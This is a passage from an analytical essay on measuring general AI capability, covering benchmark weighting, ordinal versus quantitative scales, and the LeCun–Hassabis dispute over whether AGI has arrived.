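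The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a system that is better than others at every conceivable problem. They don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight, although LeCun's paper lists that measure as infeasible partly on no-free-lunch grounds. They also don't determine whether scores rise together on the problems people care about.

LeCun's paper also argues that if a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over endless tasks, it has almost none for each, so an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry should do worse than a specialist at either. Its main example of a specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for the protein task. This argument assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, but the training experiments described earlier found that practice in one skill often helps another and sometimes harms it.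 Goldblum and colleagues point out that one kind of network has replaced many specialised methods for images and language. LeCun and his co-authors also accept that a broad system could match the specialists across many tasks by sending each one to a specialised part of itself.

### Totals that depend on the weights

Once someone has chosen the tasks, a total also needs weights. Three invented systems take two tests:

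| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Equal weights | Weights of 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 66 |
| B | 65 | 70 | 67.5 | 68 |
| C | 92 | 75 | 83.5 | 81.8 |

A ranks ahead of B when the two tests have equal weight, but B ranks ahead when the first test has 40% of the weight and the second has 60%. The order changes when the first test has four-ninths of the weight, or about 44%. The right weighting depends on what the user needs and can't be determined from the scores.

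The ranking also depends on the kind of average. With the weights kept equal, the geometric mean is 67.1 for A and 67.5 for B, so B ranks higher.

C beats both of the others on both tests, so it ranks first under any choice of positive weights. If the first test has weight w, C's lead over A is 2w + 25(1 − w), which is between 2 and 25 points depending on w. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 on the Hendrycks scorecard was also one that no positive weights could reverse.

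The more strongly tests correlate, the more often one system beats another on all of them. With 12 unrelated tests and normally distributed scores, one system would beat the other on every test in about 1 of every 2,000 randomly chosen pairs. If the tests correlated at 0.47, which is typical for people, this would happen in about 14% of pairs. At 0.79, the average correlation Zhu found among 96 AI systems, it would happen in about 42%.

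This is a good reason to take a general ranking of AI systems seriously. Such a ranking works best for comparing systems far apart in strength, such as models from different generations. The leading models in any one month are close together, so each usually scores highest on some tests, and their order depends on how much weight each test gets.

### Order without amounts

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) applies a test from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that a quantity must have amounts that can be added as well as ranked. Length passes this test, because two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as one two-metre plank. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness only ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Brock argues that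 IQ, like the Mohs scale, gives only a ranking, since a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of 70. He objects to the claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, because this requires a scale with equal steps.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same complaint about the measures in use for AI. An example with three successive models shows why it matters. They answer 50%, 88% and 98% of a test's questions correctly:

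| Scale | First step | Second step | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 38 | 10 | Slowing |
| Logarithm of the odds | 2.0 | 1.9 | Steady |
| Odds of a right answer | 6.3 | 41.7 | Speeding up |

All three scales put the models in the same order, but they disagree about whether progress is slowing down or speeding up.

The Epoch Capabilities Index in effect uses the middle scale, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply it separates models. The essay points out that this choice is a convention and other curves fit the scores about as well. Time horizons have the same problem. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance than all the progress before it.

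Benchmark designers write each new test to separate the models of the day, so a steady rise in an index can partly reflect changes in the tests. The index estimates test difficulty and model ability together, but separating the two requires assuming that scores on every test follow the same shape of curve.

These objections count against statements like "twice as capable" and against confident claims, based on one index, that progress is speeding up or slowing down. They do not show that capability has several dimensions. The Mohs scale has no unit, but it still ranks minerals in a single order by which can scratch which. The essay also leaves open whether a future theory could supply a proper scale, as thermodynamics did for temperature.

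A ranking can be useful even if it has no unit and its cause is unknown. In Zhu's data, a simple average of benchmark scores predicted most of the variation on tests he had left out, and that prediction is equally good whether Epoch AI's deep or contingent reading is correct. The distinction matters more for tasks unlike any that developers have worked on. For those tasks, there is reason to trust the average only if the deep reading is correct and a single ability underlies the scores.

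### Correlated abilities, or only achievement

Psychologists in this dispute mean something different by "general". For Gignac and Szodorai, general intelligence means that abilities are correlated across a population, however high or low those abilities are. LeCun's chess example is irrelevant to this definition, because people's abilities could be correlated even if everyone played chess far worse than a computer.

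David Ilić and Gilles Gignac question whether the general factor in language models should be called "intelligence". They define intelligence as the greatest capacity to achieve a new goal, so they count practised skills as achievement instead. In one study they cite, people took a 36-question matrix test three times and got about two more questions right each time. Other studies traced such gains to familiarity and better test-taking strategy rather than better reasoning. Because AI developers train models on millions of similar questions, Ilić and Gignac suggested in 2024 that the factor might be better called "artificial general achievement".

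LeCun has since taken a similar position. The Decoder reports that he considers current language models unintelligent and cites a saying he credits to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. Gignac and Szodorai use nearly the same saying, but they could not find a source for it in Piaget's work.

Gignac and Szodorai would not accept LeCun's proposed replacement for AGI, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". His paper defines this as the ability to adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. It measures this ability by how fast a system learns. Gignac and Szodorai reject adaptation as a definition, since skin adapts to sunlight by tanning, and they regard learning as only one of many abilities. The same objection applies to Chollet's definition. Comparing systems by learning speed also requires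 weighting the tasks if one system learns languages faster and another learns games faster. LeCun and his co-authors decide which tasks count by how much "utility" the tasks have, but they do not define the term.

The evidence on novelty has changed since 2024. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games is harder to dismiss as mere achievement, though practice on similar games may have helped. Gignac and Szodorai also asked for evidence that a general score predicts something people value, as general intelligence in people predicts school results, job performance and lifespan. For AI, they suggest scientific advances and productivity as possible measures. Scores on further benchmarks are only a first step towards such evidence.

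### Whether AGI has arrived

In 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks called *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. LeCun's paper cites it as a claim that AGI is already here and objects that command of language is not enough. The paper mentions a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

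In January 2026, Demis Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. In a 2024 article in *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quoted his definition of AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". A system could beat most adults on most written tests and still fall well short of that definition.

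Mollick takes a middle position with the phrase "Jagged AGI", which he applied to Claude Fable 5.2 in November. He asked it to turn a small keyboard with a few lit keys into a game console. It worked out how to control the lights from the code of two existing apps, and wrote six games. When he asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to build a service for equipment sellers. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

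Fable's weak spots were taste and judgement. Its first version of W. H. Auden's famously hard 1941 literature course was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game. Fable fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but found none of them on its own. This is one person's experience with tasks he chose, and he admits he can't always tell a lack of taste from a vague request. Still, it suggests that factual errors are no longer the main sign of a jagged profile.

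### Disagreements about words and about facts

People can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests one claim against several kinds of definition. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the results were:

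| What the definition counts | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position in a classification of capabilities | No |
| Profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency of learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human work | Undecided |

One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and newer systems might change some answers. But the paper fairly describes three leading definitions as three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one.

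The definition of AGI can have large consequences. Brock cites reports that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. He points out that a company could earn that much from a product nobody would call a mind.

Much of the exchange between LeCun and Hassabis is also about terminology. Both accept that finite systems specialise and that computers play chess better than people. They disagree about whether the human range of abilities deserves to be called general, which no experiment could settle.

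LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about facts. LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional" and doubts that models built on language can reach human-level intelligence. According to the headline of a later report in The Decoder, Hassabis sees humanity in "the foothills of the singularity". The singularity is the point at which AI progress would become extremely rapid.

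One of LeCun's factual arguments has not held up well. His 2026 paper repeats his view that errors accumulate as a language model writes, making it unreliable on long tasks. This argument is much weaker if the model can find and fix its mistakes, and the best public models could hardly have reached their present time horizons without doing so. His claim that specialists will beat broad systems given the same resources is still open, and developers could test it by training both with equal resources.
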